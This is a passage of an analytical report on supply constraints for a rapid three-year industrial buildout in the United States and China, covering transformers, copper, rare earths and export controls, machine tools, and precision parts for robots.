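Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because transformer makers publish little about their plants. Their model therefore can't show whether factory space or skilled labour would run out first, and a factory with plenty of copper but no free winding machines would look unconstrained. They acknowledge this limitation. *Generation Expansion Planning with Upstream Supply Chain Constraints* (2025), a related model of power-plant construction, does include manufacturing limits.

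A lack of factories, workers or electrical steel, rather than copper, already seems to be limiting the supply of transformers. Buyers face long waits today, even though the model still shows spare copper. In the model, manufacturers meet all demand for ordinary transformers until 2030, but Wood Mackenzie projected shortages of 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers in 2025, according to T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand* (2025). The model counts all steel together, so it can't show a shortage of the special steel used in transformer cores.

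The 2027 date is also uncertain. Total equipment demand in the baseline scenario doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, and copper use rises from 78% of supply to 100%. If demand rose more gradually, copper would run out later.

Some of the preprint's figures seem inconsistent. It lists 9,200 tonnes of copper for grid equipment in 2030, but the high-growth model produces 631.5 GVA of transformers that year, which would need about 42,000 tonnes at 66 tonnes per GVA. Either the model uses a larger supply or one of the figures is wrong. Even 42,000 tonnes would be a small part of American copper use, so transformer makers could probably outbid other buyers. The model doesn't allow for this because it has no prices. The study is good evidence that demand for grid equipment could rise very quickly, but weak evidence that a lack of copper would stop that growth.

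### China's grid building

China has connected power plants much faster. By Yao and Dvorkin's ratio, the 540 GW it added in 2025 would have needed about 590 GVA of transformer capacity at the plants alone. That is four-fifths of what their high-growth scenario requires for the entire American grid in 2030.

Heavy investment helps explain the difference. China spent about 608 billion yuan on its grid in 2024, according to official figures, and State Grid, the larger of its two main grid companies, plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030. China also makes more transformers than it uses. It exported about 65 billion yuan worth in 2025, according to customs figures, over a third more than the year before. The government could keep more of them at home during a buildout.

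Evidence on connection times for large Chinese factories is thinner. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* estimated that a small warehouse could get electricity in 32 days in China and about 90 in the United States. The Bank later ended the series because of irregularities in the data, including China's, and the time to connect a small warehouse is a poor guide to the time to connect a steel mill. Growth in electricity use is probably a better sign. Chinese users consumed 494 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, so the grid was able to deliver that much more.

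China's main grid problem is that many of its best wind and solar sites are in the north and west, while much of its industry is near the coast. Ultra-high-voltage lines carry power between them, but operators still curtail some wind and solar farms. Some local networks also have little room for more rooftop solar. New factories could avoid part of the problem by locating near western power plants, as some aluminium smelters have done.

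### Which steps AI could shorten

Connection studies are the easiest step to speed up because they consist mostly of simulation and paperwork. Many American grid operators are already adopting automation and AI for them, according to Berkeley Lab. A vendor quoted by EnergyNow (2026) reports significant time savings in several regions, though it has a commercial interest in reporting them.

A typical American project takes over three years to get a grid connection agreement and roughly two more to start operating. If AI cut the first stage to one year, the whole process would take about three years, just within the reference case's deadline. But the developer would have to order transformers before the connection studies were finished, or the wait for equipment would cancel much of the time saved.

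AI could also help design standard transformers that fit many sites, which Yao and Dvorkin think would be easier to exchange and repair. But Binder allows only three months for making a transformer, so most of a two-year wait is spent behind other orders. Faster design would shorten that queue only if it let factories produce more units, and utilities would have to accept the common designs.

Existing equipment might offer the quickest gains. A transformer can safely carry more power on a cold day than on a hot one, and AI could use sensor data to adjust the transformer's limit. Factories could also add night shifts, which use more electricity without needing a larger connection. This would help a machine shop that now closes in the evening, but not an aluminium smelter that already runs day and night.

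### Supply ratios

In the reference case, American industry uses an average of 30 GW of extra electricity. Factories sometimes draw more than their average, so they might need about 40 GW of new connections, or 30 GW if many of them added night shifts. At 5.67 GVA of transformers per gigawatt, that would take 170 to 230 GVA over three years. Equipment demand is about 250 GVA a year in Yao and Dvorkin's figures for 2025 and 2026, so the buildout would raise it by roughly 25–30%.

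The table sets today's American demand for power transformers at 100. If Wood Mackenzie's 30% shortage still holds, deliveries are now about 70.

| Average over three years | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 80 | 100 |
| Other buyers' needs | 130 | 90 |
| The buildout's needs | 30 | 23 |
| Supply ratio if all buyers get the same share of their orders | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supply ratio if other buyers come first | 0 | 0.4 |

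The cautious estimate assumes that other buyers' needs keep growing by 14% a year, as demand for substation transformers did between 2019 and 2025. The favourable estimate assumes that their needs stop growing, better use of transformers reduces all needs by 10%, and deliveries rise by more than 40%.

The result depends heavily on who gets the transformers. According to Tuddenham, Dvorkin expects manufacturers to supply whoever pays the most, which would favour data centres over most factories. A government could give factories priority, but then utilities would have to delay replacing old equipment. A central estimate of about 0.5 seems reasonable, lower than the 0.7 for electricity generation. At 0.5, American industrial output could rise by at most about 12%.

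China's ratio is probably about 1. If its industry kept increasing its electricity use at the 2026 pace, it would get about 55% of what the reference case needs. That estimate is low because it reflects how much power factories wanted, not how much the grid could have delivered. To meet the full need, China would have to install about 210 GVA more transformer capacity a year for industry. The expected fall in new power plants, from 540 GW in 2025 to about 350 GW in 2026, would free roughly that much capacity at transformer factories, even before China reduced its exports. Those factories would have to switch from power-plant transformers to substation transformers, and building new lines into crowded coastal regions could still cause local delays.

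## Copper, rare earths and other minerals

Transformers, motors and cables all need copper, the first metal to run out in Yao and Dvorkin's model of grid equipment. A mineral can run short because there is too little ore in the ground, because mines and refineries produce too little each year, or because a government stops exports.

Ore depletion happens over decades, and miners can usually offset it by digging more ore of a lower grade. A shortage of mines or refineries can limit supply for years even where ore is plentiful, because new ones take so long to open. An export ban can stop a factory within weeks, and the only quick remedies are stockpiles, substitutes and other sellers. Depletion is therefore a minor concern for a three-year buildout, but a shortage of mines or refineries could limit it, as could an export ban.

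### Copper from discovery to refined metal

The world isn't close to running out of copper. *Copper*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet (Flanagan, 2026), lists reserves of 980 million tonnes, counting only the copper that companies could mine profitably today. At the 2025 rate of mining, these reserves would last about 43 years. Geologists have identified 1.5 billion tonnes in total and estimate that another 3.5 billion remain undiscovered.

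| 2025, million tonnes of copper | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 1.0 | 1.8 | 23 |
| Refined | 0.85 | 14 | 29 |
| Reserves | 47 | 41 | 980 |

The world's refineries produce more copper than its mines because they also process scrap. Scrap provides about 30% of American copper supply, but over four-fifths of that scrap is offcuts that factories send back for melting. Discarded products yielded only 160,000 tonnes in 2025, or about 7% of consumption.

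A company that finds copper has to measure the deposit, design a mine, get permits, raise money and build. This takes around 17 years from discovery to first production, according to *Acid test* (2026), an account of the latest minerals outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The mine then crushes the ore and separates out a concentrate that is roughly a quarter copper. A smelter turns the concentrate into slabs of 99.8% copper, and a refinery uses an electric current to raise the purity above 99.99%. Some mines skip the smelter by dissolving the copper in sulphuric acid and recovering pure metal on site. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from this process.

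Copper delivered by 2029 will come from existing mines, their expansions and projects already under construction, so the 17 years matter less to the reference case than they seem to. But floods, mudflows and other disruptions at existing mines cut output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, over 6% of the world total, and the huge Grasberg mine in Indonesia may not fully recover until 2028. In February 2026 the conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about half the sulphur traded by sea. China then banned exports of sulphuric acid from May until the end of the year. Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo use the acid to produce about 2.7 million tonnes of copper a year, and some producers had only 30 to 60 days of supplies left.

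Copper smelters have plenty of spare capacity. Those outside China run at less than 70% of capacity. Miners normally pay smelters a fee for each tonne of concentrate, but the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero because too many smelters are competing for too little concentrate. Building more smelters would add almost no copper in the next three years, though it could make the United States less dependent on foreign ones.

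### Why copper can be scarce now and affordable later

The IEA expects newly mined copper to fall 25% short of what the world needs in 2035. That forecast is compatible with Binder's finding that depletion would barely slow long-run growth, because the two address different questions.

The IEA compares the total output of existing mines and announced projects with demand under current policies. New projects, scrap or substitutes would have to fill the gap, so the IEA isn't forecasting that users will go without a quarter of their copper. The gap was 30% in the previous year's forecast and shrank mainly because companies advanced projects in Africa. A higher copper price would bring forward more projects and persuade some users to switch to aluminium.

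Binder's result depends on mining being a small part of the economy, a premise the IEA's investment figures support. Copper mines and refineries need about $310 billion of investment through 2040, or roughly $20 billion a year, which is about 0.02% of world output. An economy doubling every year or two could easily afford several times as much.

Paying more doesn't open a new mine within a year, though. In Binder's simulations, new capital can start working within a year, but his model leaves out exploration, studies, permits and financing, which take up most of the 17 years. In the first three years, copper supply would therefore barely grow in response to extra demand, and the copper would go to the highest bidders. Over 20 years, companies could open enough mines to end the shortage.

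AI could shorten the studies and improve exploration, and investors are already putting more venture capital into AI tools for miners. But a deposit found in 2027 would still need a permit and a mine. Improving control of existing plants so that less copper ends up in the waste would probably help sooner.

### Minerals with small markets

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium and praseodymium make strong magnets for motors, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep those magnets working at high temperatures. Yttrium goes into coatings that protect turbine blades from heat and chipmaking machines from corrosive gases. The world produced only 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026).

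| Mineral | Main uses | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths | Magnets, catalysts, glass polishing | about 70% | 85% |
| Heavy rare earths, including yttrium | Heat-resistant magnets and coatings | large, with Myanmar | 99% |
| Gallium | Radar, power and communications chips | by-product | 99% |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses | by-product | about 60% |
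| Tungsten | Cutting tools, hard alloys, chipmaking gas | about 80% | about 80% |
| Graphite | Battery anodes, furnace linings | about 80% | over 90% |

The figures marked "about" are rough estimates. The 85% comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), which puts the share at over 90% in 2023. S&P Global puts China's share of refining capacity at 91%. The gallium figure, from the USGS's *Gallium* (2026), covers newly produced low-purity metal.

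The main bottleneck for copper is mining, but for rare earths it is refining. Rare earths occur mixed together, and refineries have to separate them in a long series of chemical baths. By 2035, mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes a year of the rare earths the IEA tracks, but planned refineries there could handle less than 40,000 and planned metal, alloy and magnet plants only about 18,000. Ore from a new mine would still go to China unless a refinery elsewhere could process it.

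Gallium and germanium are by-products, so their supply responds weakly to price. Nobody will produce more aluminium or zinc just to get a little more gallium or germanium. But a refinery that currently discards its gallium could install equipment to recover it, which should be much quicker than opening a mine.

### China's export controls

China began controlling gallium exports in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it retaliated against American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium.

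In October 2025 China announced much wider export rules. According to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China tightens rare earths export controls ahead of US trade talks*, they would have covered products made in other countries if these contained magnets with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. China also announced controls on graphite anodes, other battery materials and the equipment for making them.

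After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States now runs to 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

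The April 2025 licences still restrict heavy rare earths, because neither suspension removes them. China also still bans exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. In June 2026 it said it would deny ten American companies permits for such items, which include rare earths and magnets according to Sadden (2026). A buildout that started today would therefore begin under partial controls and could face the full October rules within weeks.

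### What the controls did to factories

Some carmakers cut production or stopped lines in 2025 because they couldn't get rare earths. China's total rare earth exports then recovered, but the heavy rare earths remained in short supply. Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) found that Chinese exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium had been about 50% lower since April 2025 than in the year before. Japan, the largest magnet maker outside China, had received 4% as much dysprosium from China as before, and Germany had received none.

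Yttrium is the scarcest of these minerals. China shipped 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 and 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to 王's 2026 article on the Chinese news site Guancha, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. Japan bought more from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but its total yttrium imports fell by about 70%.

Two North American coating companies paused some production in early 2026. One saved its remaining yttrium for engine makers and other large customers, and turned away small and foreign ones. The other stopped selling some products when its stock ran out. Larger manufacturers have mostly kept producing. The Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and IHI, which makes aircraft engine parts, said in November that the yttrium shortage hadn't affected their production. Big companies tend to hold stocks, and suppliers tend to serve them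 first, so the shortage may just not have reached them yet.

High-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America on 17 November 2026, compared with $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Prices in such a small market are unreliable. Reuters cited data in May showing that prices outside China had risen about 140-fold since the controls began, while *China’s rare earth grip persists despite Trump-Xi summit, BMI says* gives a 15-fold rise. Both figures imply that buyers are desperate, but neither is a good measure of the size of the shortage.

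Most manufacturers could afford even very high prices for rare earths. The IEA estimates that tripling the price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%. But a carmaker without magnets can't finish the car. The IEA also estimates that full enforcement of China's October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of all the production exposed to the rules. The actual loss would probably be far smaller, as it was when Germany lost Russian gas.

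China is still shipping magnets to the United States. It sent 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). It sent about 640 tonnes in July, so the August figure alone doesn't establish a trend.

### What China has to import

China's weakness is in bulk materials. It refined 14 million tonnes of copper in 2025 but mined only 1.8 million, about 13% of that total. The rest came from imported concentrate, unrefined metal and scrap.

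China also imports roughly four-fifths of its iron ore, mostly from Australia and Brazil, about 70% of its crude oil, and most of its bauxite (aluminium ore). It has plenty of coal, which protects its electricity supply better than its steel mills, because the mills also need imported iron ore. Oil matters less for power than for trucks, mining machinery and chemicals.

These dependencies are harder to exploit than the American dependence on Chinese rare earths. Many countries sell copper and oil, and some of them would keep selling to China in almost any dispute. Iron ore supply is more concentrated. Australia supplies about 60% of China's iron ore imports, so if it stopped exporting to China, Chinese steelmakers would lose nearly half of their ore. Australia would also lose its largest export market, which makes a ban unlikely outside a war.

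### What could help within three years

Stockpiles work fastest, provided a country fills them before supplies are cut. A year of Japan's yttrium oxide purchases from China, about 1,180 tonnes at the 2025 pace, would cost $11 million at today's Chinese price but about $1.4 billion at the European price of $1.15 million a tonne. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year for all countries outside the main supplier. The United States has announced a $12 billion stockpile, according to Webull, but it can't fill it with materials that China won't sell.

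American copper stocks reached 450,000 tonnes, about three months of use, at the end of 2025, after traders rushed metal into the country ahead of possible tariffs. Spread over three years, these stocks would provide 150,000 tonnes a year.

Substitution could free up about as much copper as the stocks could supply. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables, radiators and some electrical equipment, and plastic can replace it in pipes. If American users replaced a tenth of their copper, they would save 170,000 to 220,000 tonnes a year. Rare earths are harder to replace. Motor makers can use weaker magnets or none, but the motors are usually larger and heavier, and the factory has to redesign its product. AI engineers could speed up that redesign, but aircraft engines and chipmaking tools would still need long testing.

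Recycling would add less. The IEA expects the average recycling rate for the main energy minerals to rise from around 10% today to nearly 20% by 2040. Recycling could add somewhat more copper because the United States exports a lot of scrap that it could process at home.

New rare earth refineries would help towards the end of the period. A demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first yttrium oxide to customers in November 2026. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and the French company Solvay expects its first shipments of raw material from Brazil in 2028. Refineries outside China cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, so investors worry that China will lower its prices and drive these refineries out of business. The American government has tried to remove that risk for one company, MP Materials, by guaranteeing it at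 least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years.

Equipment may be a harder limit to overcome than money. Only one company outside China supplies the machines for an important magnet-making process, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. The IEA expects the top refiner's share of refined rare earths to fall only to 70% by 2035, even if every planned project opens on time.

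### Supply ratios

If copper use rose in step with industrial output, the reference case would need 25% more copper. The increase could be smaller, because 52% of American copper goes into buildings and consumer products, and production of many of these wouldn't need to grow. The favourable estimates below therefore use 15%. All figures below except the ratios are in million tonnes a year.

| | US, cautious | US, favourable | China, cautious | China, favourable |
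|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper use today | 2.2 | 1.7 | 16 | 16 |
| Extra need | 0.55 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Extra refined copper from mines and imports | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| Drawn from stocks | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution and scrap | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Supply ratio | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The two figures for American use are Flanagan's estimates of total consumption and of the refined copper that manufacturers reported using. American stocks grew by about 330,000 tonnes in 2025. If imports stayed at that year's level, factories could use all of this copper, and the cautious estimate assumes they use half. For China, the cautious estimate assumes that world mines add 1 million tonnes a year by the third year and that China gets its present share, a little over half. The favourable estimate assumes that mines add 2.5 million tonnes and that China outbids other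 buyers for 80%.

The United States has the easier task because it uses much less copper. In 2025 it nearly doubled its refined imports, from 0.9 to 1.7 million tonnes, an increase larger than even the cautious estimate of its extra need. If the copper price doubled from about $14,000 a tonne, Americans would pay about 0.1% of GDP more. China would need up to 14% of the world's refined copper beyond what it already uses, and producers could not supply that much within three years at any price. China's midpoint is about 0.9, close enough to 1 that modest extra substitution could cover the difference.

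In a cut-off, a country might not have enough of a mineral for its existing factories, let alone new ones. The cut-off columns below therefore show how much of total demand, including the buildout's, the country could meet if all users received the same share of what they need. The American column assumes that China stops all mineral exports to the United States, including those routed through other countries. The Chinese column assumes that China loses all imports of the material.

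| | US, open trade | US, cut-off | China, open trade | China, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | above 1 | about 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Iron ore | above 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.3 |
| Oil | above 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.2 |
| Small-market minerals that China dominates | about 1 | 0.2–0.5 | above 1 | about 1 |

The lower American figure is based on Japan's experience with yttrium. Japan's imports fell to about 30% of their former level, and a buildout would need 125% of the former level, so the ratio of supply to need is 0.24. Stocks, careful use and the refineries due in 2027 and 2028 might double it. Under today's licences, the American ratio lies between the two columns. It would be about 0.7 if magnet shipments stayed at their August level, and 0.4 if supplies of heavy rare earths stayed at half their old level.

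A ratio of 0.2–0.5 for these minerals wouldn't limit all American industry to that level, because most products contain none of them and a government could reserve the supply for the most important uses. Production of gas turbines, chipmaking machines and robots would be affected most. A tungsten shortage would affect many more factories, because machine shops cut hard metals with tungsten carbide tips that wear out and need constant replacement. The price of tungsten had already risen sixfold by April 2026.

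Another Chinese ban on acid exports could also lower the American copper ratio by reducing supply from Chile, which has supplied 68% of America's refined copper imports and makes much of its copper with acid. A full cut-off of imports would do more damage to China, which can't run its steel mills and copper refineries near their present rate on domestic ore. But cutting off China would require a naval blockade or the cooperation of dozens of exporting countries, whereas China can stop most of the world's supply of yttrium or gallium by refusing export licences.

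## Machine tools and precision parts

Machine tools shape metal, often with tungsten carbide cutting edges. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter to make round parts such as shafts. A milling machine spins the cutter instead. A machining centre is a milling machine that also drills, cuts threads and changes its own tools. Grinders remove the last few hundredths of a millimetre with an abrasive wheel. Other machine tools press, bend or punch metal into shape.

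Machine tools make the parts of other machines, including other machine tools, which is why the Japanese call them mother machines (徳田, 2026, *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念*). Toolmakers therefore have to use some of their output to expand their own plants. If they need one extra machine for every ten they add to yearly production, going from 1,000 machines a year to 2,000 would take 100 machines, or about five weeks of output at the old rate. That would be a short delay, unless the 100 included special grinders that only one or two companies make.

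### What sets a high-end machine apart

Most machining centres move along three axes: left and right, forward and back, and up and down. A five-axis machine can also tilt and rotate the tool or the part, so the cutter can reach a curved surface from almost any angle. It can finish a turbine blade or pump impeller without a worker repositioning the part several times, and each repositioning adds error.

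An ordinary machine tool might return to the same position within about ten micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the best within about one. Such precision is difficult partly because metal expands as it warms. A steel screw one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree Celsius, so an expensive machine needs cooling, temperature sensors and software that corrects for the change.

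A few components determine most of a machine tool's accuracy. The spindle is the shaft that turns the tool, often more than 10,000 times a minute, and any wobble in its bearings leaves marks on the part. Ball screws use steel balls rolling in a spiral groove to convert a motor's rotation into straight movement. If one turn moves the table 10 millimetres, an error of a thousandth of a turn puts it 10 micrometres out of position. The controller is a computer that coordinates the motors and corrects known errors as the machine cuts. Few companies make the best versions of these parts, so a toolmaker with plenty of factory space may still have to wait for them.

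### Why a modest expansion needs so many machines

A country that isn't expanding its industry buys machine tools mainly to replace old ones. If owners replace 5% of the machines each year, each machine lasts about 20 years. Growing the stock by 25% in three years requires another 7.7% a year on top of replacement, so

purchases compared with normal = (5 + 7.7) ÷ 5 = 2.5

That is the figure for the first year, and purchases would have to keep rising as the stock grew. The multiple also depends on how long machines last. It would be 3.6 if owners normally replaced 3% a year and 1.8 if they replaced 10%.

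Factories could avoid much of this by running their machines longer. With 10% more hours per machine, the country would need only 13.6% more machines, because 1.10 × 1.136 = 1.25. The last column of the table assumes machines wear out faster in proportion to the extra hours.

| Extra hours per machine | Extra machines needed | First-year purchases compared with normal | With faster wear |
|---|---|---|---|
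| None | 25% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 5% | 19% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 14% | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 15% | 9% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 25% | None | 1.0 times | 1.25 times |

A shop that runs one 40-hour shift could get 25% more machine hours by running ten more hours a week, which is much easier than finding 25% more machines. It would still need people to work the extra hours, and more hours on a lathe don't help a factory that needs a press.

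Toolmakers also have to consider how far demand would fall after the expansion. With no extra hours, purchases in the third year would be almost three times the old level. If the country then stopped growing, purchases would fall by nearly 60%, much as American tool orders collapsed after 1942. A toolmaker that had built enough capacity for the peak would have more than half of it idle, so it might prefer to keep customers waiting unless a government promised to keep buying.

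### Who makes and buys machine tools

The table is based on *German machine tool industry leveling off* (2026) by VDW, the German machine tool builders' association. It covers complete machines in 2025, excluding parts. Figures marked "about" come from VDW's percentages and a world market of roughly €80 billion.

| | Share of world production | Production | Purchases | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
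| China | 37% | €30 billion | €25.2 billion | €8.6 billion |
| Germany | 12% | €9.4 billion | about €4.5 billion | €7.0 billion |
| Japan | 10% | about €8 billion | – | – |
| United States | 9% | about €7 billion | €11.1 billion | – |

China became the largest exporter of machine tools for the first time in 2025, when its exports rose 13% and Germany's fell 10%. The United States buys about €4 billion more in machine tools than it makes, so imports cover at least a third of its purchases. The *Capital goods winners study* (2025) from the consulting firm Roland Berger found that no Western toolmaker had moved much of its development and production to the United States. A buildout there would therefore depend heavily on factories in Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

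Japan makes machine tools mostly for foreign customers. They placed more than ¥1,160 billion of orders in 2025, a record, while domestic orders were below ¥450 billion, according to the trade publication SEISANZAI Japan. Japanese companies made 41,855 computer-controlled machines that year, worth about ¥26 million each on average, according to a survey by the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (*2025年数値制御（ＮＣ）工作機械生産実績等調査*, 2026).

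American buyers ordered about 21,400 metal-cutting machines for $5.7 billion in 2025, according to monthly figures in JMTBA's *マシンツール・ワールド No.324* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *Machine Tool Demand Growing Stronger*, puts orders for cutting and forming machines at nearly $5 billion by August 2026, roughly 40% more than in the same months of 2025. But the number of machines has probably grown much less. In January, Americans ordered 4% fewer cutting machines than a year earlier but spent 23% more on them. Buyers are choosing more machines with built-in automation, such as robots that load and unload parts, which cost more but can run longer with fewer workers.

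### How far China still depends on foreign machines

China makes more machine tools than it buys, but it still imports many of the most advanced ones. VDW's figures imply imports of about €3.8 billion in 2025, or 15% of Chinese purchases. Chinese builders of advanced machines have long relied on controllers from companies such as Japan's Fanuc and Germany's Siemens, so a machine counted as Chinese production may have a foreign controller.

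According to the research firm MIR, whose analysis JMTBA reproduces, Chinese companies are now far ahead in their home market for low- and mid-priced general machines and mid-priced precision machines, including three-axis machining centres and ordinary lathes. Electric car factories already use large numbers of Chinese machines to finish big castings and battery cases.

In aerospace, Chinese five-axis machines are replacing foreign ones for mid-range parts, but the most demanding work still depends on foreign technology. Japanese companies such as Tsugami, Star and Citizen are also benefiting from new Chinese demand for their small precision lathes, which manufacturers need to make connectors for AI liquid cooling systems.

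Falling German sales suggest that the dependence is shrinking. German exports of complete machines to China fell from €1.4 billion in 2023 to €1.05 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were another 26% lower than a year earlier, according to VDW's *Key Figures of the German Machine Tool Industry* (2026). However, some German companies now make machines in China, and intense price competition there has also hurt sales. The fall therefore suggests that China needs fewer shipments from Germany, but it is weaker evidence that China can match the best German machines.

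Controllers are probably harder to replace than machine frames. Their software contains corrections for vibration, heat and wear that were developed over decades, and a factory that changes supplier has to retrain its programmers and test its parts again. A buildout in China could start by making most products on Chinese machines, but production of aircraft engines and the most precise moulds would be at risk if foreign suppliers withdrew.

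### Order books and lead times

Japanese machine tool makers received ¥223.2 billion of orders in September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier and the most in any month since records began in 1988 (徳田). AI data centres, chipmaking equipment, aerospace, shipbuilding and energy have replaced cars as the main source of growth. August orders were the second-highest on record at the time, and foreign orders reached a new high (宇都宮, 2026, *〈工作機械受注〉夏枯れかき消し絶好調継続､8月は前年比164.7％で過去2位の1978億円､外需は過去最高を更新*). Year-on-year growth slowed to 42.5% in October (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%*).

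The industry hadn't expected this many orders. In February, the association and a trade publisher both forecast ¥1.7 trillion in orders for the year, up 7.6%, according to SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan's machine tool order outlook 2026* (2026). That implies orders of about ¥132 billion a month in 2025. If toolmakers kept shipping at that rate while orders arrived at September's pace, the queue would lengthen by about three weeks every month. They have some room to raise output, since their backlog shrank in 2025, but some of the new demand will still lengthen the wait.

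Shortages of parts are already delaying deliveries. Buyers were waiting more than five months for ball screws in July, according to TechNews' *滾珠螺桿交期飆破五個月！外資揭秘 AI 點燃台灣自動化漲聲大爆發* (2026), which summarises Goldman Sachs research on Taiwanese suppliers. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Fanuc, which makes controllers, robots and machine tools, received record quarterly orders of ¥281.9 billion, but that supply bottlenecks reduced its profits. A five-month wait is short enough for a three-year buildout, but a larger rise in demand could make the wait much longer.

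Record order backlogs for Japanese machinery as a whole are weaker evidence of a general shortage, because ten combinations of machine and customer account for about 60% of the increase since January 2023 (Yoshii 2026, *Machinery Order Backlogs Reach a Record High*). Makers of other kinds of machinery may have plenty of spare capacity.

Germany has the clearest spare capacity. Its toolmakers were using about 75% of their capacity in July 2026, down from an average of 90% in 2023. Returning to 90% would raise output by a fifth, or almost €2 billion a year, equal to about 17% of American purchases. Orders rose 14% in the first half of 2026, but production was still 7% lower than a year earlier. Companies had also cut their workforce by 6% in the year to June, to about 60,000 people, so they would have to hire before they could use some of the spare capacity.

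South Korea and Taiwan probably had room to produce more at the start of 2026 as well, because their machine tool exports had fallen by 12% and 10% in 2025. Taiwan's toolmakers would still have to wait for ball screws.

### Export controls and tariffs

Japan, Germany and the United States coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The dual-use list covers many five-axis machines and others that position a tool very accurately, since these can make parts for missiles, submarines and nuclear equipment. Each government decides whether to grant a licence, so a Chinese car-parts maker may receive a machine that an aircraft engine factory can't. Some Japanese toolmakers fit sensors that lock a machine if its owner moves it without permission.

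China has more influence over the materials in machine tools than over the machines themselves. It requires export licences for tungsten, and its controls on heavy rare earths affect some of the magnets in the motors that move each axis. If China stopped selling these materials to Japan, American factories could receive fewer Japanese machines.

Multilateral export controls and China's own controls could both change during a buildout. JMTBA's *マシンツール・ワールド No.326* (2026) covers a review of the multilateral controls and additions to China's control list.

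US tariffs also make foreign machines harder to get. Swiss machine tool exports to the United States fell 43% after the US imposed high tariffs, according to Swiss SME Portal's *mem industry shows signs of cautious recovery in third quarter*. The two countries later agreed to cut the additional tariff from 39% to 15%. A government that wanted a rapid buildout could remove such tariffs within days, much faster than a new machine tool plant could be built.

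### What robots show about precision parts

Robots use many of the same parts as machine tools, including ball screws, motors, bearings and controllers. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world could make with the parts it already produces. They collected figures on the yearly output of each part and divided them by the number in one robot:

robot ceiling = world output of a part ÷ number of that part in each robot

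Precision reducers set the tightest limits on humanoid robot production. These are sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, which is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Each robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the world makes about 2 million of those a year, so the limit is the same. That is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids produced in 2025.

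| Part | Humanoid robots a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (small gears for tight spaces) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
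| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings have far higher limits. Some estimates in the table are probably too low, because public data on these parts are scarce.

These ceilings assume that robot makers get every part in the world, so usable supply is much lower. If other buyers kept three-quarters of the reducers, the ceiling would fall to 125,000 robots. Current ball screw output could supply 2.5 million humanoids if robot makers got all of it, but buyers are already waiting months for ball screws even though almost nobody is making humanoids in large numbers.

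The number of reducers each robot needs also depends on its design. Denain and Rivière assume fairly simple hands, and complex ones could triple that number. But simpler robots may be good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, and better software can sometimes make up for simpler hardware.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5–15 million. Reducers have to be accurate to within micrometres, but makers don't need the clean rooms that chips require. Chinese suppliers are also investing heavily near the companies that assemble robots.

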